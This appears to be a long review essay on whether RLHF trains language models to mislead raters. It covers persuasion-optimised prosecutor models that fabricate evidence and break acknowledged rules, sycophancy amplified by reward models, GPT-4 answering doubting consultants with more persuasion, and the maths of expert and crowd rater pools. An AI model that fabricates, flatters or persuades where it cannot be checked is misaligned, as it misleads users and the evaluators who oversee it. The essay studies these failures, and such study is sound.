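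The original researchers replied that they had set these limits deliberately, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article, and argued that many developers also have to cut texts short. They had neither told the model to deceive anyone nor explicitly rewarded it for deception. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper called its method standard and never mentioned the limits. This is slightly unfair, because a table in the appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them. But few readers would have noticed, and a developer who wanted accurate answers would normally give the model the text it had to answer from.

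The critics agree that, in theory, optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people. They report that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, which they distinguish from hired raters' labels. But they object that the experiment provides little evidence of how strong the incentive is in ordinary RLHF, and probably exaggerates its effect.

This criticism does not invalidate the measurements on people. Evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, even though they could read the passage and earned more for correct judgements. But a reward model that can't see the passage is an extreme case of the rater that Lang and colleagues describe. The reading experiment is therefore good evidence that training on such a reward can produce arguments that also mislead people with access to the facts, but poor evidence about training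 on a reward model that has the facts too.

The programming result is more reliable, because the model saw most of the problem descriptions in full and the reward came from running the program. However, that reward was a stand-in for human checking, and the training used no human approval. The result is best read as evidence that a model trained to pass a superficial check will also pass superficial checks that people devise for themselves.

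### Training that aims at persuasion

The evidence is clearer when developers reward persuasion directly. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases tried at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three rounds to convince a juror, played by another AI model. Its reward was the rise in the juror's estimated probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The researchers instructed the prosecutor to be honest.

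Before training, the prosecutors made about one fabricated claim per case. After 100 training steps with a sceptical juror, who began each case 10% sure of guilt, they made more than six. One fabricated claim cited surveillance video from a pub to support a charge of stealing a bag of clothes. The prosecutors also became more persuasive. Before training, the smaller of the two main models raised the juror's estimate of guilt by an average of 49 percentage points and the larger by 37. After training, both raised it by an average of 86. Both models also fabricated more when they played house sellers and nutritionists, roles they had not been trained for.

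Honest methods could have earned some of this reward. Across 8,800 sets of arguments, Wei and colleagues found that the tactics most strongly associated with persuasion included appealing to logic as well as distorting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe. A reward for belief change doesn't distinguish between these tactics, so training can settle on whichever is easiest to discover.

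Fabrication was unusually effective in this setup because the researchers had told the juror that the prosecutor might omit evidence but that everything it revealed was true. A human juror or rater might be less trusting.

Wei and colleagues then tried to remove the misconduct while keeping the persuasion. They listed forbidden tactics in the instructions and had the models imitate arguments without misconduct before the main training. These measures initially reduced misconduct by 6% to 45%, but much of the benefit faded as training continued. Some models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning and then broke them. The researchers also trained models to recognise fabricated evidence, which they learned to do almost perfectly, but the models still used forbidden tactics about as often as before.

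A penalty had a more lasting effect. For each forbidden tactic that a prosecutor used, the researchers subtracted 0.3 from its reward, enough to cancel the reward for a 30-point rise in the juror's estimate. After 200 training steps, the use of forbidden tactics had fallen by 55–57%. It fell by 60–72% when the models had first imitated clean arguments from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model. The penalty worked better against coercive tactics, such as dictating the verdict, than against false or distorted evidence.

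The penalty also limited how persuasive the prosecutors became. Their effect on the juror grew by about a quarter with the penalty alone, but without any safeguards it had grown by three-quarters in the smaller model and more than doubled in the larger. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's arguments restored some of the lost persuasiveness, mainly in the larger model.

Another AI model applied the penalty by comparing every argument with the complete list of evidence. This is an expert evaluator's job, and the model could do it because it had the list. To check an answer about ibuprofen this way, someone would have to supply the pharmacology. The same AI model also played the juror and measured the results, so the prosecutors could in principle have learned tactics that it overlooked. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 sets of arguments, some of them from penalised models, but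 they saw its verdicts before giving their own.

An AI juror may not respond as people do, but an earlier experiment found a similar conflict between persuasion and accuracy with human listeners. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to change people's minds and tried several ways of making them more persuasive.

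One method closely resembles RLHF. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, they generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one it predicted would change opinion most. This added 2.3 points on a 100-point scale for two openly available models. Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised their effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a 27% increase. The largest gain from training for persuasion was 51%.

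The researchers then used AI and professional fact-checkers to check the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. The methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less accurate, although nobody had rewarded inaccuracy. One possible reason is that a model pushed to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones. The newer of two versions of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to focus on facts, and fewer than 10 under other instructions.

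### How far this applies to ordinary RLHF

Ordinary RLHF rewards answers that people prefer, not answers that change their beliefs. People often prefer accurate answers when they can recognise them. The results from Wei and colleagues and from Hackenburg and colleagues therefore make a strong case against training for persuasion, but a weaker one against training for approval.

Hackenburg and colleagues also made a comparison closer to ordinary practice, between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. The two apparently differed only in how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage of learning from text. The newer version moved opinions 3.5 points further, more than double the gain the researchers would expect from ten times as much computing power in the initial stage. So a company's ordinary training can make a model considerably more persuasive. But OpenAI hasn't published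 what it changed, and the cause could be something other than training on human approval, such as better knowledge of the issues.

It is well established that ordinary RLHF gives models an incentive to persuade wherever raters can't check what they approve, but there is much less evidence that this outweighs the incentive to be accurate. The most direct test on people used a reward model that couldn't see the passage, and when Chandna and colleagues supplied the passage and made their other changes, training improved accuracy by 23 percentage points. Training on approval probably improves accuracy on questions where the reward reflects it and persuasiveness where it doesn't. Pharmacists' ratings of the ibuprofen answers should make the reward reflect accuracy better than laypeople's would, unless the pharmacists are misled too.

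## Are experts harder to mislead?

A pharmacist can protect someone from a fluent but misleading AI answer about ibuprofen only if the answer doesn't fool the pharmacist too. Whether the pharmacist is fooled may depend on what makes her an expert. She may know the subject, have time to check, reason well or be wary of polished presentation. These advantages often go together, and experiments that compare "experts" with other people rarely separate them.

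### Expert and crowd raters

In an early comparison, Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted mistakes in answers and checked which raters marked them down. They took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write twelve versions of each answer. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors, and some imitated the spelling or grammar of an English learner. Each type came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50.

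Raters saw two versions at a time and picked the better one or declared a tie. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, the chess rating system, which is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. An answer rated 400 points above another has an expected score of 91% against it, counting a win as 100% and a tie as 50%.

| Version of the answer | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
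| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| No factual errors but poor grammar, long | 1015 | 1108 |

Crowd workers rated answers with major errors only 66 points below correct ones of the same length, which gives the correct answer an expected score of 59%, where 50% means no preference. Experts rated them 270 points lower, which gives the correct answer an expected score of 83%. Crowd workers also preferred a long answer full of major errors to a short correct one. Experts didn't, but they did prefer a long answer with one minor error to a short correct one.

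The experts and the crowd then rated accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Experts rated the long correct answers 140 points higher for accuracy than the short correct ones, although neither contained a factual error. They also rated the long answers 229 points higher for helpfulness, compared with a 62-point difference among the crowd. These experts caught more errors than the crowd but still favoured longer answers.

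Wu and Aji's experts were 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, not specialists, and Wu and Aji deliberately left out questions that required special knowledge. One planted error was a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress, which most adults could catch if they were paying attention. The experts spent about two minutes on each comparison, while crowd workers could submit a verdict after 20 seconds. The difference between the groups may therefore come more from time and care than from knowledge. The experts also judged only 200 comparisons, so their ratings are imprecise.

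A more recent comparison used subject experts but had no planted errors. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed about half the time, so Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers. Even on these pairs, the experts' verdict differed from the crowd's 23.6% of the time. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and in the remaining differences one group called a tie. Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum, because pairs that produce agreement within each group are probably easier to judge. But other ways of handling split votes give estimates from 2.5% to 29.8%.

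These disagreements may not come from expertise. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the people who built the benchmark and the experts they had recruited named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items. Both groups were arguably expert, yet they disagreed about as often as the experts and the crowd had. Neither dataset has an answer key, so the figures can't show which group was right more often.

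The experts and the crowd nevertheless ranked MultiPref's six models in exactly the same order. When Jha switched from crowd labels to expert labels, models lost some comparisons and won others, and these changes mostly cancelled out. No model's overall win rate changed by more than 2.8 percentage points, which was usually too little to move it past the next model. The match was also partly luck, since two of the models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that if ten models were spread over the same range of win rates, switching groups would have an 86% chance of changing at least one model's rank, and with twenty a change would be almost certain.

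A buyer who only wants to know which of a few models is best may therefore get the same result from experts and non-experts. But a reward model learns from individual comparisons, so agreement on the ranking is no evidence that it would learn the same thing from both groups.

Jha also had three openly available AI models judge the pairs. All three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. These figures exclude the 24% to 45% of pairs on which a judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. With those pairs included, the lean towards the crowd shrank to 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the judges it could have been due to chance. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned the crowd's preferences from their training data, but didn't test this. If the lean is real, replacing crowd workers with an AI judge would do little to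 bring in expert opinion.

### Reasoning skill

Good reasoning might help a rater even on an unfamiliar subject. To test this, Alsagheer, Kamal and Kamal (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave ten people a 20-question test of rationality and grouped them by score. The participants then judged twice whether GPT-4 had correctly answered 25 multiple-choice questions of a similar kind. High scorers repeated 92% of their verdicts in the second round, compared with 45% for low scorers. High scorers disagreed with the answer key on 8% of questions, compared with 34% for low scorers.

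Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and one psychology doctoral student wrote the whole answer key. The researchers say they grouped people by test score, but they later call the groups "legal experts" and "general population participants", so it isn't clear who took part. The low scorers' consistency is also strange, because someone who tossed a coin would repeat about half of her verdicts if each verdict was either "correct" or "incorrect", as the researchers' error measure implies.

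The test that sorted the participants used the same kind of question as the task, so the high scorers may simply have known how to solve such questions. Even a larger version of this experiment would therefore be weak evidence of how a good reasoner without medical training would rate the two answers about ibuprofen.

### Familiarity without knowledge

People can feel familiar with a subject without knowing much about it. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested how wording affects judgements of short factual claims, such as where a guitarist was born. They took 40 claims, half of them false, and had a language model rewrite each in five ways meant to leave the claim itself unchanged. These versions appealed to an unnamed authority, claimed wide agreement, used emotional or sensational language, or added a little prestige.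 Then 120 people each judged 20 claims without looking anything up, and rated their confidence and their familiarity with each topic from 1 to 5.

Wording affected how often people accepted false claims, but had no clear effect on how often they accepted true ones. When people rated their familiarity at 1 or 2, they accepted about half of the false claims, and the rate didn't reliably differ from chance for any wording. When they rated it at 4 or 5, they were much more confident, and accepted 66% of the plainly worded false claims and between 73% and 78% of those with emotional or prestigious wording.

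In the framing model of Dütting and colleagues, a pharmacist's knowledge acts as an extra signal that can outweigh a misleading first impression, which suggests that wording should matter less to people who know more. A feeling of familiarity may supply no such signal. Someone who has never heard of a guitarist can only guess about him, whatever the wording, but someone who vaguely remembers him may read an impressive sentence about him and feel that she already knew it. This is a possible explanation for framing effects that appear only among people who feel familiar with a topic.

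The evidence for that pattern is not firm. De Lima and colleagues compared each acceptance rate with 50%, not with the rate for plain wording, and they report no test of whether framing affected familiar and unfamiliar people differently. Highly familiar people already accepted 66% of the plain false claims, so framing can't explain most of their errors. Appeals to authority and sensational language didn't reliably raise their acceptance above 50%. People also rated their familiarity after judging each claim, and believing a claim may have made its topic feel more familiar. All the results on false claims come from rewordings of 20 claims.

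The published figures imply that familiar people accepted roughly 85% of the true claims, compared with about 60% for unfamiliar people. Familiar people were somewhat better at telling true claims from false ones, but they still accepted more false claims because they were much more inclined to accept any claim.

In a related experiment, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants marked each problem as one they could answer immediately, might solve given more time, or couldn't solve. People who knew the answer could check the AI's answer without any explanation. People who thought they might solve the problem seemed the most likely to accept a wrong answer when a short explanation came with it. Those who had no idea how to solve it did better with explanations than with the answer alone. Partial knowledge may therefore be the riskiest, because people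 can follow an argument without being able to find its flaw.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Several experiments have tested experts by giving doctors wrong advice from an AI, or from something they believed was an AI. In one, reported in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories on a standard scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

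When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and inexperienced ones 19.8%. A hospital that compared its radiologists only on cases where the AI was right would see almost no difference between them and wouldn't learn who could catch the AI's mistakes. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the radiologists made these errors without reading any persuasive prose from a language model.

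*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle, but a trained doctor should have been able to identify them.

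The doctors didn't have to use the recommendations and could also consult conventional diagnostic resources. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted ChatGPT anyway. Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. Those averages appear to include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three.

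The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI. It also had no untrained group. The training may have helped, but it didn't fully protect the doctors from bad advice.

Researchers need to know doctors' initial answers to tell whether advice leads them to abandon correct ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors each answer 16 multiple-choice questions before seeing any advice. The doctors then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and uses a language model to answer from the passages it finds. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

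The system raised doctors' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. But in the 48 decisions where the doctor started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one, the doctor abandoned the right answer 17 times.

The passages seem to account for most of the effect. Doctors who thought at least one passage supported the system's wrong answer gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no support. The passages were real text from medical guidelines and textbooks, but they seemed to support the wrong conclusion, much as the true facts about enzymes and blood vessels seemed to support a week of ibuprofen. The researchers had hidden the titles, so the doctors were not deferring to a famous source.

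The numbers are small, and the passages may not have caused the change. Doctors rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, so those who found the answer convincing may have rated them more generously. Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the quality of the passages or show some doctors the answer without them. They also expected the session to take only 20 to 30 minutes, less than two minutes for each question and its passages, and told the doctors not to look anything up.

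Doctors were often misled in these experiments. But none of the experiments gave the same task to laypeople, so they can't show how much harder doctors are to mislead than laypeople.

### Which kind of expertise helps

Knowledge of the subject is the best-supported protection against being misled. Besides the radiologists' results, a small simulation of breast-imaging decisions, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found that the more advanced of two groups of trainee doctors had about one-eleventh the other group's odds of being swayed by the AI. The researchers want larger studies to confirm such a big effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI outputs. Senior doctors differ from juniors in confidence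 and practice as well as knowledge, so these comparisons don't isolate what protects them. When the AI was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time.

Time to check probably matters too. The same review reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, which fits Wen and colleagues' results, since their evaluators had only three minutes for a long passage. But extra time does little for evaluators who see no reason to use it. The doctors in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes for each case and could consult other resources.

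Wariness can supply that reason, but it helps only if the evaluator then checks the answer outside the conversation. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. Many of them questioned its recommendation, and GPT-4 replied with more statistics in favour of the same conclusion. When they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but generally kept the conclusion. Walsh doesn't say how many consultants accepted a wrong answer, and newer models may respond differently. Still, an evaluator who doubts an answer but only asks the AI to justify it may get a more persuasive argument for the same mistake.

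Of the four qualities, reasoning skill has the weakest evidence, which comes from ten people. None of the four helps much with an error that never appears on the evaluator's screen.

The most useful expertise for judging the two answers about ibuprofen is specific knowledge of how ibuprofen and lisinopril affect the kidneys. A pharmacist who has it can reject the fluent answer in seconds. One who remembers only that many patients take both drugs would need a reason to check the answer and a few minutes with a reference book.

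## Can a careful minority of raters correct the pooled judgement?

Suppose pharmacists make up a fifth of the people who compare the two ibuprofen answers, and nine in ten of them pick the plain, correct one. Only three in ten of the other raters pick it, and the rest prefer the fluent answer. A developer who pools the labels sees only the overall percentage of raters who picked the plain answer. Whether the woman who asked benefits from the pharmacists' knowledge depends mostly on whether that percentage is above 50%.

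### How many careful raters it takes

Write q for the share of raters who are careful, c for the probability that a careful rater picks the correct answer, and n for the same probability among the rest. The pooled probability that a rater picks the correct answer is

p = qc + (1 − q)n.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the correct answer earns the higher reward only if p is above one half. If the majority is usually wrong and the careful raters do better, solving for q gives

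q > (½ − n) / (c − n).

With c = 0.9 and n = 0.3, the threshold is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third, so the pharmacists, at a fifth of the raters, are too few. The pooled probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the rewards that best fit it put the fluent but wrong answer ahead by ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32 points. Without the pharmacists, it would have led by 0.85 points, so they cut its lead by more than half but did not eliminate it.

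The share of careful raters needed to correct the pooled judgement depends more on how often the other raters are fooled than on how accurate the careful ones are. Pharmacists who were always right would lower it only from 33% to 29%. If the other raters picked the correct answer 40% of the time instead of 30%, it would drop to 20%, and at 48% it would drop below 5%. If they were right only 10% of the time, it would rise to 50%. A developer might therefore gain more by giving ordinary raters time to look things up than by replacing the experts with better ones.

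In this calculation, a careful rater also has to know the subject. A careful rater without that knowledge has a c of about 0.5, and a pool of only such raters would produce a tie. A c of 0.9 may also be too high, given how often Jha's experts disagreed with each other, although many of their comparisons may have had no clearly correct answer.

### How training magnifies a small lead

A lead of 0.32 points sounds harmless, but reinforcement learning can turn it into a near-certainty. Developers usually penalise the assistant for moving away from the model it started as. If λ is the strength of that penalty, π₀(y) the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and r(y) the answer's reward, then ideal training produces an assistant whose probability of giving y is proportional to

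π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / λ).

With a penalty of 0.1, a lead of 0.32 multiplies the odds of the fluent answer by exp(3.2), or about 25. The table shows the results for different shares of pharmacists if the starting model gives the two answers equally often.

| Share of careful raters | Pooled probability of picking the correct answer | Reward lead of the correct answer | How often the trained assistant gives the correct answer |
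|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | −0.85 | 0.02% |
| 20% | 0.42 | −0.32 | 4% |
| 33% | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | 0.54 | +0.16 | 83% |
| 50% | 0.60 | +0.41 | 98% |

Raising the pharmacists' share of the pool from zero to 20% barely helps the woman, but raising it from 20% to 40% changes the assistant from nearly always wrong to usually right. These figures depend on the strength of the penalty and on the starting model. At a penalty strength of 1, the same lead would multiply the odds by only 1.4. If the starting model already gave the correct answer 99% of the time, training on the 20% pool would leave it correct about 80% of the time.

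Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to explain why assistants flatter users more after training. They took factual questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed with the user earned the higher average reward.

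They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased agreement with the user's mistake on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and reduced it on the others. This supports the idea that optimisation amplifies whichever tendency the reward already has. But the researchers used existing reward models, so they didn't observe a known bias among raters producing that tendency, and they support that part of their account with a theorem instead.

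Their analysis also complicates the simple threshold, because a few unusually attractive wrong answers can become more common even when correct answers score higher on average. An assistant can usually give many versions of a wrong answer, and hard optimisation favours the few with the highest scores.

### Adding more raters

Taking a majority vote among several raters makes the label worse when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. If three raters judge each comparison independently, and each picks the correct answer with probability p, the majority is correct with probability 3p² − 2p³. With p = 0.42, this is about 0.38. The fluent answer's lead grows from 0.32 to 0.49 points, and the same training would multiply its odds by about 130 instead of 25. With 101 raters, the majority would pick the correct answer only about 5% of the time.

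According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. But adding voters makes the majority almost certain to be wrong if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

Random error is fairly harmless when it affects all raters equally. Suppose every rater is tired and tosses a coin on half of the comparisons. The pharmacists' c falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and the others' n rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the threshold is still one third because both moved halfway to 0.5. The developer only needs to collect more labels to estimate p precisely. But if only the pharmacists are tired, c falls to 0.7 while n stays at 0.3, and the threshold rises to one half.

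Adding more raters doesn't average out the errors they share. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a version of Condorcet's theorem for voters who have something in common, such as their training or a blind spot. Once that common factor is fixed, each voter has some probability of being right, and their errors are independent. As the panel grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that the common factor pushes each voter's chance of being right below one half.

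Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on seven out of ten questions, but on the other three, a persuasive wrong answer lowers their accuracy to 42%. A single rater is right 69% of the time. A majority vote of three raters is right 74% of the time, because voting helps on the ordinary questions more than it hurts on the misleading ones. But a very large panel would be right only about 70% of the time, since it would get nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every misleading one wrong. The raters' high agreement on the misleading questions would also look like good evidence that their answers were correct.

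Developers who replace people with AI judges have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The effective number of independent voters in a panel of N with correlation γ is

N / (1 + (N − 1)γ),

which gives about 3.5 for those ten judges and could never exceed 4.8, however many similar judges joined them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower figure for another panel, in which the best single judge also did better than the majority vote.

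### What one more careful rater changes

A developer with money for a few more labels would like to know how much good a pharmacist's label does. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, derive a formula for the effect on people's welfare of giving slightly more weight to one rater's judgement of one question:

effect = (P_rater − P_pool) × s.

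P_rater is the probability that this rater prefers answer A to answer B, and P_pool is the probability that the pooled model assigns to the same preference. Their difference measures how much the rater can add, so a rater who agrees exactly with the pool changes nothing.

The other term, s, is the question's welfare sensitivity. It measures how much people would gain, across everything the assistant will later be asked, if training moved the model slightly towards A on this question. It can be written as

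s = α · H⁻¹g.

Here α lists the differences between the two answers' features, such as their length, their level of caution and whether they mention the kidneys. H describes how strongly the existing labels constrain the model on each feature. The vector g describes how much welfare is at stake on each feature in later questions, with most weight on questions where the model's prediction is still uncertain.

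In the ibuprofen example, let A be the plain answer. A pharmacist's first term is 0.9 − 0.42 = +0.48, and another rater's is 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12. Each pharmacist has four times the effect of each other rater, in the opposite direction, but there are four times as many other raters, so the effects cancel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such effects always average to zero once pooled training has settled. If the pool were weighted to maximize welfare, each effect would have to be zero separately, which is a stricter condition. Wherever some labels have a positive effect, the developer could increase welfare by giving them more weight.

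A pharmacist's label helps most where the pool is most wrong. If the pool already preferred the plain answer 85% of the time, the first term for her label would be only 0.05. The sensitivity term, s, could also reduce or reverse the label's benefit, because it could be small or even negative if the model learned only caution from her vote.

The formula describes the effect of a tiny change in the weight of a single judgement, so a developer can't use it to predict what a new rater with thousands of labels would achieve. It also assumes that people's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features. Wojtowicz and colleagues define welfare as giving people what they prefer, which is a poor measure when people prefer an answer because it fooled them. But the designer can choose whose preferences count, and counting only the pharmacists' would bring the formula closer to measuring accuracy.

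### Small groups and close calls

The pharmacists raised the pooled probability from 0.30 to 0.42 but still failed to correct the pooled judgement. A smaller shift can succeed when the rest of the pool is evenly divided. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters whose working conditions have changed their judgement, and suggests that those who rate distressing material for long periods might come to prefer replies that offer immediate reassurance.

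If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the reassuring reply by δ, the pooled probability rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the rise is 0.03, so an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the reassuring reply leads by about 0.12 points. Under a penalty of 0.1, that lead multiplies the reply's odds by about 3.3.

Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't reduce the bias, because the fraction f would stay the same. The extra raters would also add less information than the same number of independent raters. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

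The arithmetic is correct, but the numbers are only illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect of distress as a hypothesis, and most of the evidence they cite about strain comes from content moderators, who do a different job. The same calculation applies to any minority that consistently leans one way, including a careful one. A few pharmacists could decide the comparisons on which ordinary raters are divided, though they would be outvoted when most raters prefer the fluent answer.

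### Ratings with nothing behind them

All of these calculations assume that a label expresses some judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched a public dataset for people who had scored exactly the same exchange more than once. One person scored an offer of help in reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers classified 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and attributed 25 of them to the rater having no real opinion. Because they selected the cases for these differences, the cases show that such ratings exist but not how common they are.

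The developer could average out this noise by buying more labels if it were random, but in a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests were, it wasn't. More consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than less consistent ones. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent raters would improve a reward model, and consistent raters aren't necessarily accurate. A developer also couldn't easily avoid hiring inconsistent raters, because raters' backgrounds, politics and personality scores explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

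### Weighting raters by skill

If there are too few pharmacists, the developer could count each of their labels more than once. With weight w, their effective share of the pool is wq / (wq + 1 − q). In the ibuprofen example, this share exceeds one third when w is greater than 2. Counting each pharmacist three times would raise the pooled probability from 0.42 to 0.56, so the correct answer would lead without any new labels.

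Weighting raters requires the developer to record who gave each label, and many don't. When Jha looked for public datasets for comparing different groups of raters, one had been released only as averaged scores, with no rater identities. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, training with the right weights for each rater on each question can reproduce any weighted average of the raters' preferences, while weighting everyone equally can reproduce at most one set of preferences, whichever questions the developer asks.

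The developer must also find out which raters deserve the extra weight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes a common approach, which adds a reliability number for each rater to the reward model. The higher the number, the more closely the rater's choices follow the rewards. But each rater has only one number for all subjects, so a pharmacist's ratings would count as much on contract law as on drug interactions. Another proposal, *PEBS* (2026), corrects for raters who use a 0–100 scale differently. This stops a generous scorer from distorting the average, but it can't help if she scores wrong answers higher than right ones.

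A similar method, **Dawid–Skene estimation** (1979), estimates the correct labels and the raters' reliability together. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes how it alternates between two steps. The first step finds the most likely label for each item, giving more weight to raters with lower estimated error rates. The second compares each rater's votes with those labels and updates her estimated error rates. Each rater has a separate error rate for each kind of label, so the method can allow for someone who often wrongly accepts but seldom wrongly rejects.

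Dawid–Skene often beats a simple vote. In *Help! Need Advice on Identifying Advice* (2020), crowd workers marked which sentences in Reddit posts gave advice, and the Dawid–Skene labels agreed with experts' labels better than majority votes did. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation of five expert and seven mediocre raters, with three raters labelling each item. Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7% of the correct labels, while majority voting and a vote weighted by estimated reliability both recovered 85.4%.

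The method can fail badly when answers mislead most people in the same direction, and neither test included such answers. Suppose two pharmacists and eight other raters judge many comparisons like the ibuprofen one, and the pharmacists are right 90% of the time and the others 30%. Their votes would fit a false explanation equally well, in which every correct answer is reversed and the pharmacists are right 10% of the time and the others 70%. If the computer starts from the majority's labels, as it commonly does, it will settle on the false explanation and treat a pharmacist's vote for the plain answer as evidence against that answer.

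Including ordinary questions can prevent this. If most comparisons aren't misleading, the majority will be right on most of them, and raters who do well on the ordinary ones will gain weight on the misleading ones. Suppose pharmacists are right on 95% of ordinary questions and other raters on 80%. The best weight for an independent voter who is right with probability a is ln(a / (1 − a)), which gives 2.9 for a pharmacist and 1.4 for another rater. The ratio is 2.1, just above the factor of 2 required for the correct ibuprofen answer to win. A slightly smaller difference in skill on ordinary questions would not be enough.

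The estimate of a rater's reliability also depends on who else judged the same items. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) points out that a very reliable rater can look unreliable if most of her items were also judged by unreliable raters. A developer who gives all the hardest medical questions to the pharmacists and to raters who know little medicine might therefore wrongly conclude that the pharmacists are unreliable.

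### Questions with known answers

The developer can tell which of the two explanations is right by mixing in questions whose answers experts have already settled. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of videos labelled for how engaged the viewer looks, is an older example. It prepared trusted labels for 1,157 of its video clips, had every rater judge some of those clips, and discarded raters who agreed too little with the trusted labels. It then applied Dawid–Skene to the rest.

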